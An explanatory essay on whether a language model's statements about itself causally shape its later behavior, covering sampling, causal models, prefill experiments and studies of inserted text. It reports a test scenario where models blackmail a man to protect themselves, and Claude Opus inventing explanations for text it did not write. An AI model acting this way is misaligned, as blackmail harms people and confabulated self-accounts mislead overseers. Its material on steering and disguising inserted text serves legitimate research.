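# How a language model's statements about itself feed back into its later behavior

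## What is a language model's self-description, and how does it get back into the model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. When a user asks an assistant about itself, it may answer that it is careful, that it enjoys puzzles, or that it is only software and doesn't enjoy anything. A *self-description* is a statement a model makes about its own traits, values, preferences, intentions or nature.

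A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. So when the model writes "I am careful," that sentence becomes part of the input for whatever it writes next. It is harder to determine whether the sentence makes the model act more carefully.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token in Claude covers roughly 3.5 characters of English. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the process in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. If it picks "all", the program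 adds that word to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, and anything else very little. The program repeats these steps until the reply ends.

In *autoregressive generation*, a language model produces one token at a time and adds each to the text it uses to predict the next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes the model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, called the *context*, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. The formula does not distinguish tokens the user typed from tokens the model produced.

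A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draws are. The network gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and the program turns scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. If the textbook's four numbers hold at T = 1, then lowering T to 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cuts "that" to 0.02, while raising T to 2 flattens them to about 0.35 and 0.15. Even at a temperature of zero, Anthropic warns, identical inputs can produce different outputs. So one model can describe itself differently on two occasions by the luck of the draw, and whichever description comes out is the one that stays in the text.

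### A question about caution

When a user asks an assistant "Are you cautious?", software puts the question into a *chat template* before passing it to the model. The template is a fixed format that uses special marker tokens to label each stretch of text by role. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, lists the usual roles: *user* for the person's messages, *assistant* for the model's, and *system* for directions on how the model should act, which usually come first. The formatted text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The model receives the whole labeled conversation as a single sequence of tokens and continues it.

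The network computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. "Yes", "I" and "That" may all be likely. Sampling selects "Yes", which is added to the context. About a dozen passes later, the reply reads "Yes, I tend to check twice before I commit to anything", and a marker ends the turn. The feedback loop began within that sentence, because the network computed every word after "Yes" with "Yes" in its input.

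Now the user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. The network has no memory of the first question outside the text it is given. By default, a program that uses Anthropic's developer interface resends the whole conversation with each request and adds the model's last reply as an assistant message, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. The second request therefore contains the system text, the question about caution, the sentence about checking twice, the question about the restaurant, and the marker that opens a new turn. The network computes its advice from all of this text. If sampling had instead produced the first reply "Not especially, I like a bold move", the same network would now be answering the restaurant question from a different input.

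*Attention* carries information from the earlier sentence to the later one. It is the central component of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. At each position in the text, the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, called a key, at that position and every earlier one. The closer the match, the more information the network takes from that position. For a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ, both of length d, the share is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d). The network repeats this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. A sentence can get a large or tiny share of attention depending on what the network learned in training, so the presence of "I tend to check twice" doesn't determine how much it affects what the model later says about restaurants.

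A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory" and gives its size as a million tokens for recent Claude models and 200,000 for others. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the software may drop the oldest messages first or replace them with a summary. A self-description from early in the conversation can then be lost or survive only in paraphrase.

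Many current models also write out *reasoning* before they answer. They generate it in the same loop, so a line such as "I should be careful here" is part of the input to the answer even if the user never sees it. The software determines whether that line stays in the context for the next turn. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on recent Claude models, but on older ones it removes the reasoning and keeps only the visible replies.

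### What training leaves in the weights

A tendency toward caution can also be stored in the *weights*, the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns any input into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and a conversation doesn't change them. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, prompting changes only the context and the network's activations, the intermediate values of the computation. A self-description can therefore affect the rest of a conversation only through the context, and it won't be in a new conversation unless a person or program puts it there. A *trained disposition*, meaning a tendency stored in the weights, carries over to the new conversation unchanged.

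Developers train a language model in two phases. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, web pages and code. The resulting base model continues text of any kind, and may well continue a question with another question. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. This dataset is much smaller than the pretraining one (Šekrst gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion). Developers then adjust the model toward answers that score highly with human judges, or with a second network trained to predict the judges' preferences.

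Pretraining and post-training both supply material for self-description. Pretraining text is full of people describing themselves, and of stories and arguments about AI. Post-training dialogues can include some where the assistant says what it is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a network to produce text as many different *personas*, characters with coherent traits, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, "I am cautious" is first of all a statement by the Assistant, a character distinct from the network that generates it.

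### Saying and doing

Most of what a language model does is produce text, so its self-descriptions are harder to distinguish from its behavior than a person's are. "I am cautious with other people's money" and "I would rather write prose than verse" are self-descriptions. "I will always ask before I delete anything" is also a self-description, because it states an intention, and so is a score of eight out of ten on a questionnaire about caution, even though it looks like a measurement. A model is behaving, rather than describing itself, when it advises a user not to put their savings into a restaurant, or when, as a coding assistant, it asks for confirmation before deleting a folder.

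Suppose the user returns ten minutes later, asks "Would you say you're a careful sort?" and gets a second yes. The same weights make both answers likely, and the second would have been likely even if the user had never asked before. A factor that shapes two things and so makes them agree is called a *common cause*. The first yes also makes another yes a natural continuation of the transcript, and the model can give that answer without handling money or folders any differently. The second yes therefore doesn't show that the first made the model more careful.

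Careful advice about the restaurant would be better evidence because it is behavior rather than more self-description. But the common cause could explain this too. A model trained toward caution will tend to call itself cautious and to give cautious advice, so the two will match even if neither influences the other. The *feedback effect* is the change in later behavior that comes from having the self-description in the context. To isolate it, an experimenter has to keep the model, the instructions and the later question the same, change or remove the self-description, and then measure something other than more self-description.

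The usual tool for this is *prefill*, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn and the model then continues or answers from. It works because a model has no record of its past replies apart from the transcript. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, observe that any model could receive another model's conversation history and act as if it had been the one talking. An experimenter can therefore replace "Yes, I tend to check twice" with "No, I'm quite reckless", leave every other token unchanged, and ask about the restaurant.

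The meaning of "prefill" varies a little. Anthropic uses it only for text in the last message, which the model then continues. For example, a developer who writes "The answer is (" gets back a single letter. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject this kind of prefill, though developers can still write earlier assistant messages themselves. Hugging Face's software for open models lets developers write both earlier messages and the start of the last one, and also lets them begin the model's reasoning. An experimenter may write a sentence that the model would hardly ever produce, so an effect found with it may not carry over to *on-policy* text, which the model generates itself.

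### The skeptical view, and a reply

Many researchers doubt that a model's self-descriptions deserve this much attention. They think the model learned to make such statements from text about people and AI, and that its behavior has other causes.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They think the model was most likely mimicking human self-reports. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls most apparent self-knowledge "self-narration", driven by learned conventions about how AI systems describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, likewise argue that a model's self-description expresses a theory of AI assistants in general and contains little that is specific to that model,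 so it is a poor guide to how the model will behave. Šekrst argues that developers can train a model either to sound conscious or to deny being conscious, so a trained "I have no feelings" is no better as testimony than a trained "I have feelings".

The simplest answer is that a model's behavior comes from its weights. Training on tasks shapes what the model does with money and folders, while training on other dialogues shapes how it talks about itself, and the two need not agree. Marks and colleagues describe, without endorsing, a more dramatic answer called the "masked shoggoth". In this view, the network is an alien agent with its own purposes and the Assistant is a mask it wears, so the Assistant's statements about itself are weak evidence of what the network will do.

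Šekrst argues that a statement counts as evidence for the inner state it reports only if it is about the machine that produces it and depends on that state. These conditions concern how the statement is produced, not its later effects. A statement can fail both and still change what the model says next, because a false sentence enters the context in the same way as a true one. Shanahan and colleagues, who think of dialogue systems as playing roles and caution against taking their self-reports literally, observe that a system goes on playing the character it has played so far, and that the conversation extends or overwrites the brief description of that character it started with.

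The skeptical view contains two separate claims. The first is that self-descriptions come from training text and involve no introspection. The second is that they are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that the process produces them but they have no effect on what it does next. The first claim may well be right, but the second is much harder to defend for a system that takes its own output as input, and a short formal argument shows that its strict form is false. A skeptic can still argue that the effect is small, fades within a few turns, changes only how the model talks about itself, or is overridden whenever the weights favor different behavior. Testing this weaker position takes experiments, because the mechanics of generation don't settle it.

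## Why can a stated self-description not be causally idle?

If self-descriptions were epiphenomenal, a model would behave the same after writing "I'm bold" as after writing "I'm cautious". Anyone can test this by rerunning a conversation with only that sentence changed, whereas a similar claim about a person is very hard to test because nobody can return the person to the same state of mind. The way language models generate text also answers much of the question without an experiment.

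### The argument in steps

Suppose we fix a model and a prompt, x, where x is everything in the context before the self-description. The model writes a self-description, s. We then ask a follow-up question, always worded the same way, and the model responds with a behavior, b, such as recommending the friend's restaurant as an investment.

1. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the text in the context.
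2. The sampler uses those probabilities and a random draw to pick a token, and each draw is independent of the others.
3. The weights and x are the same in every run, so two runs can differ only in the tokens that the sampler happened to pick.
4. The self-description s therefore depends on x and on the draws that went into writing it.
5. The later behavior b depends on x, on s, and on fresh draws that come after s.

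It follows that the luck that produced s can reach b only by way of s.

These premises condense a model by Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. They write token generation as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of independent noise. One function stands for the network, and another stands for the sampler, with a noise value in place of the random draw. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this process as common to all language models. Squeezed into two steps, it becomes

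s = f(x, u₁)

b = g(x, s, u₂),

where u₁ is all the noise during the writing of s and u₂ is all the noise after it. Any text between s and b is part of what g computes. Because u₂ is independent of u₁, finding out that u₁ happened to produce "I'm bold" gives no information about u₂. So for any exact string s that the model might write,

P(b | x, s) = P(b | x, do(s)).

The left side is how often b happens in runs where the model produced s itself, and the right side is how often b happens when someone types s into the transcript.

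### Finding a sentence and putting it there

The "do" in the formula marks an intervention. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) defines this as setting a variable to a fixed value, replacing the mechanism that normally produces it. Here that mechanism is the sampler, and the experimenter overrides it by writing the sentence in.

Finding that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value often give different answers. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can be sure the prize is there, and P(prize | box 1) = 1. A person who knows nothing and decides to open box 1 will find the prize half the time, so P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½. The probabilities differ because the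 prize's location is a common cause of the expert's choice and of what is found in the box. For an onlooker who already knows the location, the two probabilities agree, because the onlooker learns nothing from the expert's choice. The weights and the prompt correspond to the location of the prize, and premise 3 holds both constant.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example in which a language model, asked for its favorite color, answers that it is blue, the color of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue is an intervention, and the continuation may change the subject, for example by asking the user a question. A counterfactual is what this same reply would have been with "purple" in it, and finding it requires reusing the same noise values. In their illustration, the counterfactual reply calls purple the color of lavender. The counterfactual also depends on how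 the sampler uses its noise, which the probabilities alone don't determine. The equation above avoids that difficulty because it concerns only rates across many runs.

The equation guarantees that any difference between the "cautious" runs and the "bold" runs is an effect of the text, but that difference could still be zero. An exact zero is very unlikely, though, because attention shares are exponentials, which are always greater than zero. In a standard transformer, every earlier token therefore contributes something to the computation at each later position. For the effect to vanish, those contributions would have to cancel out exactly for every possible continuation. That could happen by coincidence, or rounding could erase a very small difference, but there is no reason to expect either in general. The words that come out may still be identical. At temperature zero, the program takes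 the most likely token, and a fall in its probability from 0.90 to 0.89 won't change which token that is.

### When the weights do the work

Suppose an experimenter gives one model the same prompt 100 times. In 70 runs it writes "I'm cautious" and in 30 it writes "I'm bold", always in exactly those words. A later question offers it a gamble. It accepts in 14 of the 70 cautious runs (20%) and in 15 of the 30 bold runs (50%). If those are the true rates, the text causes the whole gap of 30 points. An experimenter who typed "I'm bold" into all 100 transcripts should see about 50 gambles, compared with 29 when the model supplied its own description. (With only 100 runs the rates would be rough. The standard error of the gap is about 10 points, so a careful experimenter would want a good many more.)

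Before the first token of the reply, the network did the same computation on the same input in all 100 runs and arrived at the same probabilities. The model therefore could not have started those 30 runs in a bolder mood that caused both the self-description and the gamble. Even a decision already fixed at that point would be the same in every run, so it couldn't explain why the runs differed.

When two different models describe themselves differently, most of the gap in their behavior can come from their weights, so a larger gap isn't necessarily better evidence that self-descriptions matter. Suppose model A writes "I'm cautious" and takes the gamble 10% of the time, while model B writes "I'm bold" and takes it 60% of the time. When the experimenter replaces A's sentence with "I'm bold", A takes the gamble 12% of the time. The sentence therefore accounts for 2 percentage points of the 50-point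 gap. The other 48 remain when both models have the same sentence in their context, and they come from the weights.

This is the common-cause objection, and it is mostly correct in the second case. The equation doesn't help there because the weights differ between the runs, which violates premise 3. The premise also fails for a single model if the prompt varies. A system prompt with an instruction to give daring advice will make a model more likely to call itself bold and more likely to recommend the restaurant. So if a researcher gives twenty models a questionnaire and finds that the ones with bold answers gamble more, the finding helps show how well self-descriptions predict behavior, but not whether they feed back into it.

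The second example also leaves B untested. Typing "I'm cautious" into B's turn might lower its rate from 60% to 58%, or to 20%. A feedback effect is specific to the combination of model, prompt and sentence, so a small effect in A doesn't guarantee a small one in B.

### Hidden text, rounding and paraphrase

The equation holds only if x includes everything the model had read before it wrote s. What x most often leaves out is reasoning text. Suppose the model first writes "This user seems to want excitement" where the experimenter can't see it. That line makes the model more likely to write "I'm bold" and, if it stays in the context, more likely to take the gamble. Because the line also varies from run to run, it is then a hidden common cause of both. If the software deletes the reasoning before the model reaches the gamble, the reasoning can affect the gamble only through the text that remains,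 so the equation holds again once s includes all of that text. But the comparison is misleading if the reasoning stayed in the context and is missing only from the saved transcript, and the experimenter can't detect this from the transcript.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Thought Branches*. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 points. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The hinted answer became more common as they added more of the reasoning, usually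 gradually rather than at any single sentence. The hint had shaped the reasoning, and the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence to the answer even after the hint was removed. Someone who saw only the original reasoning and answer could not have known that the hint had influenced both.

Rounding is a smaller worry. Graphics chips round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on what else the chip is processing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions 50 times on several open models, alongside varying numbers of other prompts, and recorded the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was greatest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with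 the number of prompts on the chip. Server load could therefore, in principle, affect both the self-description and the later choice. To produce a gap of 30 points, it would have to shift them in the same direction again and again, which is hardly believable. With a gap of half a point, the possibility is worth ruling out, and experimenters can do so by typing in the self-description at random, regardless of server load.

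Grouping matters far more in practice. The equation is about exact strings, but a model rarely uses the same words twice, so experimenters nearly always sort replies by meaning. Of the 70 cautious replies in the earlier example, 35 might be a short "I'm cautious" and 35 a long paragraph of qualifications. If the model gambles in 30% of the runs with the short reply and 10% of those with the long one, the average is still 20%. If all 30 bold replies are short, they should be compared with the short cautious replies, which reduces the gap to 20 points (50% against 30%). The other 10 points of the original gap come from the length and style of the long replies. Text still causes all 30 points, but they can't all be attributed to the word "cautious".

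Macar and colleagues found that sentences with similar meanings can have very different effects. In their test scenario, a model can protect itself by blackmailing a man whose affair it has discovered. They inserted sentences that might deter the model into its reasoning, such as ones expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, or took from other models or contexts, mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences that the same model generated at that point, filtered to express the same idea, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the surrounding text, because by the equation, the same string in the same place has the same effect whoever put it there.

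### How much the argument leaves open

A self-description's effect may be real but too small to matter. In the same blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues tested the influence of sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" in the reasoning of four models. They resampled the text from each such sentence onward and kept the runs in which the idea never came back. The distribution of outcomes moved by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. On a yes-or-no choice at even odds, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan for the blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences work more as rationalizations than as causes.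 They still aren't completely idle, since they are in the context and the network processes them like any others. But they are about as close to idle as a self-description is likely to get, and a skeptic could fairly cite them as an example of what the weaker skeptical position predicts.

The argument also doesn't establish which way a self-description will shift behavior, or for how long. "I'm cautious" could make a model *more* likely to gamble, if people in its training text tend to say such things just before they make an exception. The sentence may also shift the next ten words and then make almost no difference after that.

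The equation also doesn't show that the meaning of the words matters. By the same reasoning, everything in the context has some effect, including the sentence "The office is on the third floor" and any typo. To show that a self-description has an effect because of what it says about the model, an experimenter needs to compare it with opposite claims of the same length, paraphrases, and sentences that have nothing to do with the model.

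There is reason to expect the meaning of a model's self-description to affect its later behavior. The people who wrote the training text knew things that the text doesn't contain, including what they themselves were like. A careful person tends both to write "I'm careful" and to act carefully, so a network that learns to predict such text learns to treat the words as evidence about the conduct that follows. It makes the same inference when it has generated the words itself, even though no careful person wrote them. Ortega and colleagues use the term *delusions* for mistakes of this kind, in which the model takes its own output as evidence about the world. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell" at random. At the next step, it takes the name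 in the text as evidence that Maxwell is the author and continues accordingly. Human writers' self-descriptions correlate with their conduct because their character causes both, but when a model generates both, the self-description itself influences the conduct.

Douglas and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes such delusions, and they find that it reduces them in small models that play simple games. Developers use training of this kind to turn base models into assistants, so a modern assistant may rely on its own statements less than a base model does.

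### What lies behind the report, and what comes after it

Doubts about introspection concern whether a model's inner states cause its reports. Whether those reports affect its later behavior is a separate question, and a result on one doesn't answer the other. Researchers can test the first by changing an internal tendency, such as boldness, and seeing whether the report changes. Even if it does, the training that changed the tendency may have separately taught the model the matching sentence. They can test the second by changing the report and seeing whether the behavior changes.

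The two invented examples show that a self-description's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on later behavior. In the 100 runs of a single model, the same weights and prompt produced both "bold" and "cautious", and chance determined which word appeared in each run. The runs did not differ in any trait when the model made these statements, so the statements gave no information about how one run differed from another, yet they moved its behavior by 30 points. Model A's "I'm cautious" accurately describes a model that gambles one time in ten, but changing the statement makes almost no difference to what the model does. A large feedback effect is therefore not evidence that the model knew something about itself.

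### Dennett's robot and Velleman's reply

Philosophers were arguing about a similar loop well before language models existed. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to a chair's center of gravity, which helps predict when the chair will tip over but isn't a part of the chair. He takes the self to be a similar abstraction, the main character in an autobiography that each person keeps composing. To show that such a character doesn't need a real self as its author, he imagines a machine that he stipulates isn't conscious and that writes novels, the latest of which begins "Call me Gilbert." He then puts the machine on wheels and gives it a television eye, and the story starts to follow the robot's travels. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the same soon happens to Gilbert in the story. In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) maintains that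 this kind of fiction is not an illusion, and compares it to the Equator.

In Dennett's account, events shape the story. Velleman argues in "The Self as Narrator" (first published in 2005 and included in *Self to Self*, 2020) that the story can also shape events. A robot that can report being stuck in a closet could also announce that it is about to go into the closet, and then go in partly because it had said so. Velleman imagines a robot with competing motives to fetch batteries from the supply closet and a book from the library. A separate module composes the robot's story and is built to keep the story and the robot's movements in agreement. If the module announces that the robot is going to the library, this disposition strengthens the motive to go there, and the robot goes. Velleman calls such an autobiography "both fictive and true" because the module could have written a different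 story, but the robot acts out the one it wrote.

He doesn't think a narrator can make just anything true by announcing it. The announcement decides the outcome only when the competing motives are fairly close in strength, and a robot that badly needs batteries will probably get them whatever it has said. Token probabilities behave similarly, as Fu and colleagues point out in explaining their results. If a token's score rises by 1 and the other scores stay the same, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.996. A self-description that raises the score by the same amount in both cases will therefore change an uncertain choice much more than a nearly certain one.

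Velleman also offers evidence from people. He reports that people who predict that they will vote turn out at a higher rate than average. Stated that way, the finding is open to the common-cause objection, because keen citizens are more likely both to predict that they will vote and to do it. The experiments he cites on emotion are more convincing, since the researchers changed what people believed about themselves. Subjects with artificially induced feelings of arousal acted annoyed or euphoric depending on whether they took the feelings as a sign of annoyance or euphoria.

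A language model still differs greatly from Velleman's robot, which has a module designed to make its conduct fit its story. Autoregressive generation allows a model's statements about itself to affect its later conduct, but it doesn't ensure that the conduct will match the statements. Training may have produced a tendency to match them, since people in the training text often do what they have said they will do. But it may equally have produced a model that mainly keeps its later descriptions of itself consistent with its earlier ones, and gambles as often as it would have anyway.

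## What happens when a false self-description is written into the model's turn?

A model could describe itself consistently and still gamble as often as before. An experimenter can check this by inserting a self-description that contradicts the model's usual answers into its turn, then observing what it does. It is harder to tell which feature of the inserted text caused any shift, and whether the model would ever have written such text itself.

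### The procedure and its controls

In the example of caution, the experiment has four steps.

1. Find a stable baseline. Ask the model in several wordings whether it is careful with money, and go on only if it nearly always gives the same answer. Also record how often it takes a gamble when the conversation contains no self-description.
2. Write a self-description that contradicts the baseline, such as "I'm quite reckless with money". A sentence that agrees with the baseline can't show much, because the model would probably have behaved that way anyway.
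3. Insert the sentence into the model's turn and leave every other token as it was.
4. Measure behavior other than more self-description, here by offering the gamble.

Suppose the model takes the gamble in 20% of baseline runs and in 38% of runs with the inserted sentence. The claim of recklessness may not account for all of that 18-point increase, so the experimenter should also test the opposite statement, "I'm very careful with money". If gambling rises to 30% after that sentence too, most of the increase comes from mentioning money and temperament at all, and only 8 points depend on which trait the model claims. Inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather, shows how much any extra text in that position changes the choice. The experimenter should also try paraphrases, because the effect may depend on the wording. If "I throw my money around" has no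 effect, the experimenter has learned about the effect of the word "reckless" but little about self-description.

The last control uses a statement that the model sampled in another run. If 3 of 100 baseline runs produced "I'm a bit of a gambler, honestly", the experimenter can insert that sentence into fresh transcripts. The sentence is in the model's own style and could have appeared there anyway, so the result can't be a reaction to foreign wording. Unfortunately, this control conflicts with the first step, because a more stable baseline contains fewer genuine contrary statements, and there are none to reuse if the model never calls itself reckless.

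Without irrelevant text as a control, an experimenter can greatly overestimate the effect of a self-description. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to other models as a system prompt and measured their choices on 110 either-or questions. A description of about 500 words shifted the probability of a given choice by 12 percentage points on average. Unrelated prose of the same length, about ocean currents or everyday scenes, shifted it by 9 points, and two samples with no added text differed by 4 points through chance alone.

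### Indie games or blockbusters?

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens when text inserted into a model's turn contradicts its preferences. The study used trivial preferences because a model that backs away from an inserted wish to take over the world may be reacting to the content as a result of its safety training. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote thousands of questions such as "Tea or coffee?" that avoided politics, ethics and AI safety, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. The researchers asked a model each question in seven paraphrases and kept it for that model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

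They then inserted text that argued for the other option, in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, they wrote the start of a train of thought and broke it off mid-sentence. Claude models don't accept text in their hidden reasoning, so for them this was a visible imitation of a reasoning section at the start of the reply.
- In the direct answer, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the reply, also broken off mid-sentence.
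- In the past turn, they wrote a complete earlier reply, followed by a user message asking for one final answer.

In the main comparison, the tested model had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for the assigned option. The text was therefore roughly in the model's own style, though the model would have been very unlikely to write it if simply asked the question.

Wang and colleagues define *resistance* as a final position that goes against the inserted text, including replies that hedge away from it. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of cases when the text was in its reasoning and in about 32% when it was in a past turn. The paper gives inconsistent figures for text in the direct answer. One breakdown implies about 19%, but a tally of resisted replies gives 74 out of 652, or 11%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resisted altered reasoning in 30.1% of cases.

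Inserted text had a very large effect on what Opus said it preferred. On questions it had answered the same way all seven times, inserting a few sentences of reasoning made it give the opposite answer about half the time. A false past turn did so about two-thirds of the time, and a false opening to the reply did so more than four-fifths of the time.

The same experiment also shows how strongly the model's original preference influences its choice. Wang and colleagues repeated it with text that argued for the option the model already favored, and compared the odds of resistance (the chance that the model resists the text divided by the chance that it doesn't). In all eight models, the odds were higher with contrary text than with agreeing text, by factors from 6.5 to 32.4. If a model resists contrary text 30% of the time, a factor of 32.4 means that it resists agreeing text only about 1.3%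 of the time, and a factor of 6.5 means about 6%.

| Model | Stable questions | Contrary text: odds of resisting | Contrary text: odds of noticing | Another model's wording: odds of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 652 | × 32.4 | × 1.7 | × 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 578 | × 16.8 | × 1.8 | × 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 494 | × 6.5 | × 1.7 (not significant) | × 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 673 | × 13.5 | × 3.7 | × 1.0 |
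| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 458 | × 8.5 | almost never noticed | almost never noticed |
| Gemma 3 27B | 667 | × 17.2 | almost never noticed | almost never noticed |
| Qwen3-coder | 633 | × 7.9 | almost never noticed | almost never noticed |
| DeepSeek V3 | 346 | × 7.8 | almost never noticed | almost never noticed |

Ratios above 1 are expected here, because to go against agreeing text, a model has to abandon an answer it gave seven times out of seven. The ratios are better read as a measure of the trained preference than as a sign that the models detect tampering. In a further test that supports this reading, Wang and colleagues brought back the questions on which Opus's baseline answers had been less consistent, and found that its answers to those were much easier to shift. Similarly, Velleman's narrator decides the outcome only when the competing motives are close in strength.

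### Noticing and resisting

After each reply, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The question couldn't influence the reply because it came afterward. Opus answered "not me" for 34% of the contrary texts inserted in its reasoning, 35% of those in the direct answer and 9% of those in a past turn. It never answered "not me" for text it had written. Sonnet 4.5 answered "not me" more often, for 89% of the texts inserted in its reasoning and 66% of those in the direct answer.

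Detection accuracy was almost unrelated to whether a model resisted the insertion and reverted to its own preference, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models, places and directions. In the direct-answer condition, Opus flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of trials, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. When the text was in a past turn, these figures were 4% and 28%.

Two further manipulations are more informative than the correlation because they change how noticeable the text is without changing its argument. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text, which multiplied the odds that Opus would notice it by 4.7 but didn't change resistance on average. They also tried to make the text harder to notice by giving its author five of the tested model's genuine replies to imitate. For Opus, detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively.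 Resistance also fell, but by less. So noticing may add a little to resistance, but most resistance seems to come from the preference itself.

The results were similar for questions about ethics and the model's own values. With altered reasoning, Opus resisted more often (86.8% of cases, up from 48.7%), but its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, barely better than guessing. This measure averages the share of inserted texts it flags and the share of genuine texts it correctly claims. When Opus objected, it almost never said that the text wasn't its own, and usually blamed the question or treated the earlier answer as its own mistake.

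Opus also took responsibility for inserted text about trivial matters. In one transcript, the text inserted as its earlier turn was praise for manicured lawns. When asked for a final answer, Opus chose a wildflower garden and explained that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value. Opus had not written that first answer, so it made up the explanation to fit the transcript. The researchers sorted by style 596 replies in which the model resisted the inserted text. In 63% of them, it returned to its usual answer with a phrase like "actually" or "on reflection", and in 40% it gave its usual answer without mentioning the change.

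Detecting inserted text can affect a model's behavior when its instructions make the detection relevant. A system prompt warning that someone might have inserted text raised Opus's resistance by 17 to 45 points, depending on where the text was inserted. The warning also made Opus go against its own genuine answers more often in the past-turn condition, in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

### Who typed the sentence?

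Since a model has no record of who wrote a sentence, the same transcript gives the same chance of a "not me" whether an experimenter typed the sentence or the sampler produced it. The model can go only by how well the text fits what it would have written. For a piece of text s, Bayes' rule gives the odds that someone inserted it:

P(inserted | s) / P(own | s) = [P(s | inserted) / P(s | own)] × [P(inserted) / P(own)].

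Suppose a model answers "lawn" in 1 run out of 200, and an experimenter who inserts an answer always inserts "lawn". The word is then 200 times as likely to appear when the experimenter inserts an answer as when the model writes its own. If the experimenter edits half of all transcripts, the odds are 200 to 1 that "lawn" was inserted. If the experimenter edits only one transcript in a thousand, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the model wrote it. If the experimenter instead inserts an answer the model sampled in another run of the same prompt, that answer is equally likely to appear with or without an insertion, so its content gives no evidence of where it came from.

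The same reasoning implies that a model should sometimes classify its own text as not its own, when sampling happened to produce an unlikely output. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 7.9% of the text it had generated in the reasoning condition.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at what happens inside the network. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When a model reads a token to which it had given probability p, the token's *surprise* is −log p, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The *entropy* of the model's prediction is the surprise it expects on average, and it is low when the model is confident. They appended tokens of varying likelihood to a fixed text and found roughly

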